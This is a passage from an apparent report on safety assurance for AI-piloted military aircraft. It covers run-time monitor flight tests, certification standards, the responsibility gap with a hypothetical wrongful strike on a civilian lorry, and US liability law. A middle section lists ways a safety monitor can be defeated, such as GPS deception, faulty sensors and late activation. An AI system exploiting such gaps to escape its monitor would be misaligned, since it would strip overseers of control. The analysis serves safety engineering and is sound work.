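These flights showed what an AI pilot could do, but flying well inside its limits reveals little about whether a monitor would stop it from exceeding them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of those limits on the X-62A. The system tested, Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller that makes a level 180-degree turn.

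Guardrails first simulates that turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin at any point along it, which becomes h. The simulation uses only commands the aircraft can carry out, which addresses the problem of running out of g. Guardrails then calculates the blend:

**command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command**

**λ = e^(−βh), when h is zero or more**

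The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin h is large and reaches 1 when there is none left. Engineers choose β to set how early the backup takes effect. Suppose, for illustration, that h is in feet and β is 0.005 per foot. With a margin of 1,000 feet, λ is less than 0.01 and the pilot has almost full control. With a margin of 200 feet, λ is about 0.37, so if the pilot pushes for 0 g and the backup calls for 2 g, the jet receives a command for 0.74 g. At zero margin, it receives the full 2 g command.

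A human pilot flew 14 test points, each checking one or more limits, in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The pilot's instructions were to try to break the limits. In one test the pilot pulled back hard to demand far more than the permitted 4 g. In another, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. When the jet approached a geofence, Guardrails banked it until it was flying parallel to the boundary, and the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll it across. The hardest tests combined all the limits, and one of them was a ten-minute run of repeated attempts to break them.

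The jet never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits. The paper reports a 100 percent success rate, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept the commanded g-force within the limit, but the jet overshot because its real response is more complicated than the simple delay in the model. Engineers could fix this by setting the commanded limit slightly lower. The overshoot was harmless, but it shows that a proof about the model does not automatically hold for the aircraft.

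In the tests, the jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails could reduce this by taking over more firmly, but the pilot would then have less control. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. In some tests, the jet lost speed rapidly while inside all of its limits because Guardrails was not controlling airspeed. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

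A skilled pilot trying to break a limit is much better evidence than the same number of uneventful hours, since the monitor has to work every time. But the tests left out most of what makes a CCA hard to protect:

- Guardrails never supervised an AI pilot, although its design treats human and AI commands alike. Software can reverse a command far faster than a human hand can, which might make the bobbing worse.
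- It had no other aircraft to avoid. The researchers list collision avoidance as future work.
- Its model of the jet ignored wind and assumed an angle of attack of zero.
- The reported tests did not include deliberately false sensor data.

Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety software for robots, so an independent repeat of the tests would be valuable.

The Air Force's Test Pilot School has since come closer to testing limits on an AI pilot. In April 2026, under its HAVE HOLIDAYS programme, it put another company's AI agent on the X-62A and tested safety rules designed to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The announcement does not give the results or state whether the agent ever tried to break a limit.

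### What a monitor can miss

Hobbs and colleagues looked for ways to defeat a monitor before anyone flew it, using a planned flight test called "Have Leash". In the test, a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed jet, and run-time assurance would keep the wingman from hitting its leader or leaving the test range. A second monitor would end the experiment if the wingman exceeded limits on quantities such as airspeed, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

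The researchers asked what would happen if each signal between parts of the system was wrong, missing, early or late. This method can uncover accidents in which every part works as designed, such as when two parts use different units. The table shows some of the problems they found.

| Problem | Effect on the monitor | Remedy planned for "Have Leash" |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | It calculates a safe command for the wrong situation | The safety pilot compares the instruments with the view outside |
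| Different units | Its correct command becomes a wrong one on arrival | Both parts use the same format |
| Wrong geofence | It keeps the aircraft inside the wrong area | The system checks whether the operator's entries are plausible |
| Slow calculation | Its correct command arrives too late | The computer keeps time in reserve |
| Activation after a limit is already broken | It may have no safe command to send | The system warns the crew before they turn it on |
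| Turbulent wake behind the leader | It has no information about the wake | The safety pilot watches for it |

Some of these are easy to prevent once anticipated. If the monitor commands 500 feet per second and the aircraft treats the number as knots, it will try to fly almost 70 percent too fast, but a preflight check should reveal the mismatch. Late activation is also predictable. A jet flying at 250 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of about 3.7 kilometres. If the monitor activates when the jet is heading straight for a boundary 2 kilometres away, the jet will cross the boundary even if it makes that turn.

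A faulty sensor is more serious because the monitor and the neural network receive the same report of the aircraft's position. One false reading can defeat both, just as one broken radio could cut off both of the S-70's controllers. With the gradual GPS deception described earlier, a monitor could keep an aircraft inside a geofence that was 1.5 kilometres out of place. A wrong model has a similar effect. If a monitor had used the same faulty weight and balance figures as the autopilot in the YFQ-42A crash, its predictions would have been wrong too.

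In "Have Leash", the last remedy for many of these problems is the safety pilot. If the monitor stops sending commands, for example, control passes to the pilot automatically. A CCA has nobody on board, and its supervisor may have no link or too little time to intervene. The aircraft therefore needs a separate source of information, such as a second navigation system that doesn't depend on GPS, and a safe default action if the monitor fails. That default may need to vary with the terrain, because flying straight and level might be safe over an empty desert but could cause a crash in a valley.

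The planned test also assumed daylight, good weather and no enemy. If an unrelated aircraft came close, the safety pilot would take control. The list of hazards is therefore a minimum for a CCA, which might have to fly at night while an enemy jams its sensors.

The plan included training some networks with the run-time assurance monitor switched on and others with it off. Training with the monitor on prevents simulated crashes, but a network might learn to rely on the monitor to correct it. The monitor would then become part of normal flying, and the aircraft would lose some of the benefit of having a backup. Comparing the two kinds of network would show whether this happens.

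Even a perfect monitor enforces only the limits that engineers have expressed as numbers. A CCA that mistook an airliner for an intruder could follow it for an hour at a permitted distance without triggering the monitor. Run-time assurance cannot replace the supervisor's judgment in such a case.

### What flight hours can prove

Developers could also simply fly the aircraft for a long time and count the failures. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). This chance drops to 5 percent when rN is about 3, which gives a simple rule for a test without failures:

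**95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ N**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 100,000 hours, a developer needs about 300,000 hours without a failure. If one failure happens, the total needed rises to about 474,000 hours.

At an assumed 200 hours a year each, the 150 CCA due by the end of the decade would take ten years to fly 300,000 hours. It would take less flying to show that CCA have serious accidents no more often than the MQ-9 did by the early 2010s, at 4.58 per 100,000 hours. The fleet would need to fly about 65,000 hours without a serious accident, which would take a little over two years.

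Testing alone cannot show that rarer failures are rare enough. Civil regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that would take three billion hours without one. Hobbs and colleagues warn that conventional verification of autonomous control might need hundreds of billions of hours, though the study they cite is about miles driven by autonomous cars. The number depends on how rare the failure has to be, but in each case it is far more than a new aircraft could fly in testing.

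A software change may undo the claim, because the flight hours are evidence only about the version that flew. If the Air Force updates mission software overnight, as Shield AI expects, a strict count would restart at zero after each update. Engineers can argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid, but they have to analyze the change to support that argument. The flights also have to resemble the intended use, since 300,000 hours of quiet patrols would reveal little about combat under jamming.

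Run-time assurance can greatly reduce the testing needed, because testers can check the AI pilot and the monitor separately. If the AI pilot tries to break a limit at most once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails to stop at most one attempt in 1,000, the two together would break a limit at most once in 100,000 hours. Testers would need 300 hours without an attempt to show the first rate and 3,000 attempts without a failure to show the second, each with 95 percent confidence. They can provoke those attempts, as the pilot did with Guardrails. At one every two minutes, 3,000 attempts would take 100 hours. The combined rate would hold with at least 90 percent confidence.

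The evidence for the monitor can also remain valid after an update to the AI pilot, provided the monitor stays the same and the new software doesn't put it in situations the evidence doesn't cover. This is a strong argument for using run-time assurance on aircraft whose software changes often.

The saving depends on the AI pilot and the monitor not failing for the same reason. If a sensor fault misleads both of them once in 10,000 hours and the aircraft then breaks a limit, the aircraft will break limits at least that often, however well the monitor does in other tests. Developers therefore have to test shared sensors separately. The Guardrails results also fall far short of 3,000 attempts. If each of the 14 test points counts as one trial, a record with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19 percent per trial.

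### How authorities propose to approve learned software

Because testing cannot prove very low failure rates, civil aviation authorities approve conventional software largely by checking how engineers developed it. The engineers write down what the software must do, link each part of the code to a requirement, and test it against that requirement. This method does not work for a neural network, because none of its thousands of numbers corresponds to a requirement such as staying above 5,000 feet.

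One proposal extends the checks to the training of the neural network. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Mishra and Palanisamy, 2023) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked on the proposal with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration has also worked with the company. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The proposal turns the V into a W by adding stages for data and training. Before the usual tests on the aircraft, developers have to show that the training data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that the trained network performs well on data not used in training.

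The approach suits a camera system that recognises runways, because developers can list the kinds of runway, weather and light it will meet, but they cannot make such a list for air combat.

Standards bodies are trying to turn such ideas into a common procedure. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product is a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. Slides from the same month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, while EUROCAE's working group page listed the end of 2026.

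Another standard, ASTM International's F3269-21, would let developers rely on the monitor instead of proving that the network itself is safe. It and its earlier edition contain the first recommendations for certifying aircraft with run-time assurance, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. This approach suits a CCA better than the W-shaped process does, at least for limits on height, area and separation, because engineers can analyse the monitor even if they cannot describe every combat situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents a related safeguard as a way to certify neural networks.

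EASA has gone furthest towards formal rules. It sorts AI into three levels: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 cooperates with a person, and Level 3 is advanced automation. In November 2025, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover software assurance, the people who work with the software, and ethics, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

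The first proposal would not cover an AI pilot like those on the X-62A or a future CCA. It prepares for Levels 1 and 2, while an aircraft that continues its task after losing its link would be closer to Level 3. The proposal also lists only supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Controllers for air combat often use reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error.

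EASA deals with both in a separate concept paper, Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The paper is non-binding technical guidance. In a summary for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described it as a "Proposed Issue".

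## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what the aircraft does

A run-time monitor can keep an aircraft inside an approved area, but it can't check whether a vehicle the aircraft attacks there is military. If the targeting software gets that wrong and civilians die, some philosophers think it could be unfair to hold any person responsible for the deaths. They call this a responsibility gap.

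### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar case about autonomous weapons. Their shared reasoning has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When a machine chooses its own target, its designers, commander and supervisor may all lack foresight of a particular attack, or control over it.
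3. A machine cannot bear moral responsibility.
4. So nobody is responsible for that attack.

Matthias illustrates the first step with a Mars rover that a technician steers from Earth. A sandstorm hides a hole, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls in. Nobody would blame the technician, who could neither see the hole nor react in time. Matthias then imagines a rover that learns from its own video which ground is easy to cross. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that caused it. The programmer can argue that the algorithm was sound and that the rover learned the rest on Mars.

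Sparrow also argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave nobody to blame, but concludes that it would be unethical to use weapons that typically have this result.

### A strike on the wrong vehicle

Suppose a commander sends an AI-piloted aircraft to destroy mobile missile launchers. The commander approves attacks on that type of vehicle, anywhere in a large area, for six hours. After an hour, jamming cuts the aircraft's link to its human supervisor, and it searches without oversight for the next 25 minutes. Its software then classifies a civilian drilling lorry, with a long mast folded over the cab, as a launcher. The aircraft fires a missile, which kills the three people in the lorry. The supervisor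 finds out when the link returns.

The case is hypothetical, and US Air Force policy would not allow it because a human operator must control a CCA's weapon release. Under Directive 3000.09 the aircraft would count as an autonomous weapon, because the commander approved a type of target and let software choose which vehicle to attack.

Suppose also that, in tests, the software mistook one civilian lorry in 500 for a launcher. If 300 civilian lorries cross the area in six hours, and the errors are independent, the chance that it picks out at least one of them is

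**1 − (499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 45%**

On average, it would attack 0.6 civilian lorries. If the area also contains two real launchers and the software recognises each with 90 percent probability, it would attack 1.8 launchers on average. A quarter of its attacks would therefore hit civilians, even though the error rate sounds tiny.

If the commander gives a narrower order, covering one valley for 20 minutes, and only ten civilian lorries pass through, the chance of a wrongful attack falls to about 2 percent. A civilian lorry could still be hit, but the commander would have taken far more care.

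### What each person knew, chose and could have prevented

| Person | Knew | Chose | Could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | The error rate in tests | The training data, and how certain the software must be before it attacks | Some errors of this kind |
| Commander | The error rate, if anyone passed it on | The area, the type of target and the time limit | This strike, by approving each target or sending another aircraft |
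| Supervisor | The aircraft's position until the link failed | Nothing after that | Nothing after that |

None of them knew about this particular lorry, which is the fact that the second premise relies on.

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the designers. They may have told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer accepts that risk. And an autonomous machine can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. In a related argument, Matthias says that a manufacturer hands control to the operator by explaining in a manual how the machine will behave. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour in use.

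But this argument is strongest for machines that go on learning after delivery. If the aircraft's software stays fixed during the flight, engineers can reproduce the mistake by feeding the recorded images of the lorry into the same version. They may still be unable to explain it, since Matthias is right that people can examine a neural network only by testing its responses. They could have tested it on similar images before the flight, though. An average of one error in 500 might mean that one lorry in 500 is a drilling lorry and the software misidentifies every one. Designers who never tested it on drilling lorries, in a region full of wells, would have been careless.

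Matthias argues that error rates don't settle who is responsible, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. This is persuasive about the lorry, since the commander could not have foreseen which lorry the aircraft would hit. It is less persuasive about the commander's order, because a 45 percent chance of hitting one is easy to foresee and reduce.

Sparrow's own example avoids this problem because it involves no error. In it, an aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. He concedes that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, it may be similar enough to long-range artillery that the officer who orders its use is responsible for what it hits, as he would be for a stray shell. Misclassifying a lorry is much more like a stray shell than like a decision to kill prisoners, so Sparrow's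 argument is weaker against present software than against the machines he imagined.

Robillard (2017) disputes the whole thesis in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about responsibility for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Robillard's later work argues that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or something people have constructed, like an institution. If he is right, the decision always belongs to either people or the machine.

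### Could the aircraft itself be responsible?

Sparrow argues that a machine can't be held responsible because it can't be punished. In his view, being responsible means deserving praise or blame, and so possibly punishment, and punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. Dismantling the aircraft would not punish it, because it would not suffer. A machine that could suffer would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be morally no better than sending a soldier.

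Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to bear the blame for killing. The comparison helps explain how commanders could lose control of a weapon without anyone else becoming responsible for what it does, though a vehicle classifier, unlike a child, almost certainly has no intentions.

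Daniel Tigard, whom Oimann cites, suggests that people could sanction a machine by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. That would be sensible after the lorry strike, but it would be a repair rather than a punishment. Oimann rejects treating these weapons as moral agents, because their original programming and hardware still limit what they can do.

People may be tempted to blame the machine anyway. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight in which participants appeared to treat the AI as a moral agent. According to the paper, overseers who do this may wrongly assume that the AI's recommendations take moral considerations into account. A supervisor who made that mistake might check a target less carefully.

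### The same strike by a remotely piloted aircraft

If the crew of an MQ-9 received the broad order instead and the jamming cut their link, the aircraft would fly a stored route and attack nothing, so the people in the lorry would survive.

If the link holds, the pilot and sensor operator watch the lorry on video and must decide whether it is a launcher. If they decide it is and fire, the same three people die. But in this case someone formed a belief about this particular vehicle and could have waited, asked for another opinion or refused to fire. Afterwards, investigators can ask the crew why they thought it was a launcher.

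The crew may still be blameless. If the folded mast looked exactly like a missile tube and they checked everything they reasonably could, they made an honest mistake. Remote piloting therefore guarantees that a person judged the target, but not that anyone deserves blame. The commander's order, the quality of the intelligence and the design of the camera are the same in both cases.

A human pilot may also exercise little judgment about what to attack. Sparrow points out that a fighter pilot may rely on a computer that labels each contact as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the label is wrong. Oimann describes research by Merel Ekelhof on an F-16 attack with GPS-guided bombs. Other personnel had planned the mission and validated the target before take-off, and the pilot mainly had to fly to a point from which the bomb could reach it, so having a pilot on board made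 little difference to who chose the target. But somebody had approved that particular target, which nobody did for the lorry.

### Blame, explanation and compensation

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who owes an explanation or who owes compensation. The software's mistake, the commander's order and the jamming all helped cause the three deaths. But causing harm isn't enough to deserve blame. If it were, the enemy's jammer operator would be guilty of killing the people in the lorry.

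*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms, describes four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain a decision to others. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public institutions. In an active responsibility gap, no human is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

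The lorry strike could create some of these without the others. If the commander gave the narrow order and the designers had properly tested the software on drilling lorries, there may be nobody to blame. The air force could still give the victims' families a public explanation by publishing the order, the test results and the recorded images. That explanation might be incomplete, because engineers may be able to show that the software mistook the mast for a missile tube, but not why.

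Compensation depends even less on blame, since a state can pay for damage that nobody culpably caused. Oimann objects that money does not close the gap philosophers worry about, because victims may want someone punished. She draws on John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no suitable person exists. That desire is understandable, but it does not make a commander guilty if they acted carefully.

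### Are commanders responsible for the risk they accept?

Many critics of the responsibility gap think the commander is the obvious person to hold responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander in Sparrow's example had control, because they could have chosen not to activate the weapon, and foresight, because anyone who activates an autonomous weapon knows it may make errors. Wood (2024) argues that in almost every case some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it.

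This works well for the broad order. A commander who knew the error rate and still approved six hours of attacks in busy traffic was reckless with civilian lives, and deserves blame even if no lorry is hit. Under the narrow order, the commander accepted a 2 percent risk, perhaps to stop missiles that would have killed many more people. They are responsible for that decision and should have to justify it, but they may have done nothing wrong. Wood's "everything" goes too far if it includes blame for faults a commander could not have discovered, such as mislabelled training images.

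Oimann raises a more difficult objection. A commander is fairly blamed only for what they knew or should have known, and it is hard to say how much they should know about complex software that others trained. Officers learn how soldiers behave by training them, but a commander receives this software from a company. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker's paper for the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for deploying it.

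Someone has to give the commander the error rate and the conditions in which it was measured. If the company or the air force withholds it, much of the blame moves to them. A commander who never asked for it would share that blame, because the commander had a duty to find out.

### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Other philosophers would spread responsibility across everyone involved. Oimann reports that Sven Nyholm compares a military robot to a child who gardens at a parent's request while the parent supervises. In his view, the robot acts as part of a team that humans start, supervise and can stop, so those humans are responsible for what the team does. The comparison is weaker when the link is down, because the operators can't then supervise the aircraft or stop it.

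Sharing responsibility does help when several people were each a little careless. Suppose the designers tested too few drilling lorries, an official left the error rate out of the manual and the commander didn't ask about it. Each contributed to the deaths, and Oimann notes that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are involved. But if all of them took proper care, none of them is to blame.

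*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. Even in the careful version of the case, an air force chose to field a weapon that could attack while out of contact, when it could have made the aircraft hold fire whenever the link failed. This is a good reason to hold the air force answerable for the gap, though it leaves open whether fielding the weapon was wrong.

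An institution could also name a responsible person before the flight. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard similarly propose a "moral gambit," in which people willingly accept responsibility in advance for outcomes they cannot predict.

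Consent answers part of Sparrow's worry that officers would be punished unfairly, provided they can refuse without ruining their careers, but it does not make them guilty. If a general signs for the aircraft and the lorry strike results from an error nobody could have found, punishing the general would be merely symbolic. The signature is more useful before the flight, because it gives the general a strong reason to ask about drilling lorries.

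### Can a responsibility gap be acceptable?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Oimann also describes, compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a set level of strain. If it collapses under less, someone is at fault. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, and making it stronger would have cost too much, perhaps nobody is at fault. Likewise, a weapon that meets a properly chosen standard of reliability could kill someone by accident without anyone being to blame.

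This describes the narrow order fairly, but a bridge is usually built for the people who take the risk of crossing it. The people in the lorry gained nothing from the weapon and had no say in the standard it had to meet. A military could partly answer that objection by requiring the software to make fewer mistakes than human crews do in the same conditions. Patrick Taylor Smith points out that human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody is accountable, so a ban on every weapon that sometimes causes such deaths would be hard to apply consistently.

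Peter Königs has argued that responsibility gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this is incoherent, because a gap in responsibility that leaves everyone indifferent isn't a gap. He is right that people should care about such a gap, but they can still accept it, as they accept deaths from rare vaccine side effects, so long as the benefits are large and somebody keeps trying to reduce the harm.

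Oimann and Tollon suspect that the two sides often talk past each other because they make different assumptions about what responsibility is. If responsibility is a fact about a person's control and knowledge, we can discover a gap but no policy can close it. If responsibility depends on how a society holds people to account, the society can close a gap by changing how it does so. The proposal to accept responsibility in advance makes much more sense on the second view.

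### The moral crumple zone

People may blame someone for what an aircraft does even when nobody is morally responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology.

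One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to understand the many warnings. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification, under which an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

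The 2018 crash of an Uber test car is closer to the lorry strike. The car's software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that would probably have saved her. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges.

After the lorry strike, the supervisor would be in the same position as that driver. The Air Force says a human operator keeps command of a CCA at all times. Reporters would soon ask who that operator was, and the answer would be the supervisor, whose screen had been blank for 25 minutes.

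Operators can still be at fault, and Elish doesn't claim otherwise. The Uber driver may have been watching a television programme, and the Air France pilots made serious mistakes. If the supervisor had seen the link weakening and ignored an instruction to recall the aircraft, they would deserve some blame too. Investigators have to establish what the supervisor could see and do in the time available before treating the job title as evidence of control.

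Adding a person to approve each strike could make this worse if the approval is a formality. *Don't blame me* found that limiting an overseer's options can improve accuracy but weaken their moral responsibility, and it warns that designers may offer "pseudo-choices" to keep a human nominally in charge. Suppose the link had worked and the supervisor had seen a label reading "launcher" and a blurred image, with four seconds to press a button. Pressing it would have recorded a human decision, but the people who designed the screen would deserve more of the blame than the supervisor.

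## Legal liability and accident investigation

A court can order compensation for a death without deciding who deserves moral blame. But in the United States, victims of a military aircraft accident usually have to prove that a particular person or company was careless, and the government and its suppliers have defences that other defendants lack. Carelessness is harder to prove when an AI was piloting, because the main evidence of why the aircraft flew as it did may be a software log that the military holds.

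### A collision in peacetime

Suppose a CCA is flying from its base to a training area in the United States. Its mission software turns it away from a storm and into the path of a light aircraft. The collision kills the two people in the light aircraft, and falling debris injures three people on the ground.

On 7 July 2015, an Air Force F-16 hit a Cessna near Moncks Corner, South Carolina, killing a father and son. Air Combat Command's *F-16 Midair Collision Accident Investigation Released* (2016) attributed the collision to both pilots' inability to see and avoid the other aircraft, and to an air traffic controller's directions. The family sued in April 2017. Three months later, the government admitted that its employees' "acts and omissions" had caused the accident, according to the Associated Press (2017). Flying's *U.S. Government Accepts Responsibility for July 2015 Midair* identified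 those employees as Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controllers. The government disputed the size of the damages but agreed to pay $6.8 million, according to Motley Rice, the family's law firm.

The Federal Tort Claims Act made that suit possible. It lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, including members of the armed forces, much as they could sue a private employer. Claimants must first apply to the agency involved, within two years, and can go to court if it denies the claim or takes longer than six months to decide. A judge then decides the case without a jury.

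Because the controllers had made mistakes, the family did not have to prove that the F-16 pilot had been careless. In the CCA case, the software is not an employee, so the claimants have to find a human mistake that led to the turn, and their chances of winning depend on what that mistake was.

| What went wrong | Likely result under the Act |
|---|---|
| A controller directed the CCA towards the light aircraft | The claim can proceed |
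| The supervisor ignored a traffic alert | The claim can proceed |
| A technician loaded the wrong software version | The claim can proceed |
| Officials chose to fly CCA without a sensor that detects small aircraft | The exception for policy judgments probably blocks the claim |
| The software made a mistake that careful staff could not have expected | The claim fails because no employee was negligent |

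The exception for policy judgments covers any "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion. Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and whether the choice involved policy, such as weighing safety against cost. Colonel Helfrich said after the YFQ-42A crash that the Air Force accepts risk in testing so that it can field CCA sooner, a statement Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes in full. Government lawyers could cite this as a policy choice to defend a decision to fly early, but not to defend an official who skipped a test that Air Force rules required, because that official had no choice to make. Detailed, mandatory test rules would therefore help victims bring claims, as well as helping engineers.

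The last row of the table matters most to people on the ground. Some states make an aircraft's owner pay for damage below it even if nobody was negligent, but the United States does not accept this strict liability under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. It does not pay punitive damages either. The LSU Law Center cites *Laird v. Nelms*, a 1972 case about damage from a military jet's sonic boom, in which the Supreme Court confirmed the bar on strict liability for unusually dangerous activities.

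Under a separate law, the Military Claims Act, the military can pay for harm from its non-combat activities without proof of negligence. This would suit the people hit by debris, but the military decides these claims itself and courts rarely review its decisions.

The government can also be the claimant. If the light aircraft's pilot caused the collision, the United States could seek the price of the CCA from the pilot or the pilot's insurer. In 2024 the government recovered $2.02 million from private defendants after a collision in which the Navy lost an MV-22 tiltrotor, according to the Justice Department.

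### The contractor defence

The claimants might also blame the companies that made the CCA. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover independent contractors, so victims have to sue contractors directly, usually under state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* explains.

The companies' main protection comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out of the helicopter. His father argued that the maker, Sikorsky, should not have designed an escape hatch that opened outwards, since water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

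The U.S. Supreme Court held that the maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the maker warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning follows from the exception for policy judgments, which bars suits against the government over its choice of design. Suits against the maker would let juries second-guess the same choice, and makers would raise their prices to cover the cost.

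The Court gave two examples of the defence's limits. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker remains responsible for leaving out a safety feature. If it orders a stock helicopter by model number, it has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens.

The US Supreme Court relied on both examples in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* in April 2026. A Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at a US base in Afghanistan in 2016. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. The Court voted six to three to let an injured soldier's suit against Fluor go ahead, because the government had not ordered or authorised the conduct the soldier complained of. It added that the *Boyle* defence generally does not apply if the government's specifications did not address the alleged defect.

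### Can a learned controller meet "reasonably precise specifications"?

No US court appears to have decided this. The answer probably depends on what the Air Force examined before it approved the software.

A contract might specify only a result, such as staying at least 500 feet from other aircraft. A CCA that hits a light aircraft has not conformed to that specification, so the maker fails the second condition. If the contract contains no rule about other aircraft, the maker fails the first condition. A contract could instead require the software to avoid a collision in 999 of 1,000 encounters. The maker could then argue that this collision was the one failure the government had accepted. That argument is weaker if the software failed for a reason nobody in government had considered, such as ignoring slow aircraft.

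A maker might also argue that the trained network is itself a precise specification. Every aircraft carries an identical copy of the network's numbers, which in one sense makes it more precise than any engineering drawing. But the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the first two conditions ensure that a government officer considered the design feature in question. An officer cannot tell from thousands of numbers that a network tends to turn towards slow aircraft, so approving the numbers should not be enough to meet those conditions.

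The maker would have a much better case if Air Force engineers had chosen the training conditions, studied the controller's behaviour in simulation and approved it anyway. Courts have protected makers of ordinary hardware after this kind of joint work. In 1989 an appeals court protected the F-16's maker from a claim over wiring that a pilot's widow blamed for his death. The government had been extensively involved in the design. The specification would cover the CCA's late reactions to slow aircraft if the Air Force's engineers had seen them and accepted the risk, but not if they had only reviewed the software in general and never seen the problem.

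If the maker retrains the controller for an update, approval of the earlier version means little for the new one. If the Air Force installs the update overnight without reviewing the changes, the maker may have no approval to rely on.

The third condition, the duty to warn, covers only dangers the maker knows about. If debris from the YFQ-42A crash had injured someone, the maker's lawyers could argue that the Air Force knew the autopilot was new. The injured person would ask whether anyone at the company had already noticed the error in the weight calculation. A company that never looked for the error would have had nothing to disclose, so the rule gives makers little reason to search for faults. The Air Force therefore has to require tests in its contracts.

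### When several companies share the aircraft

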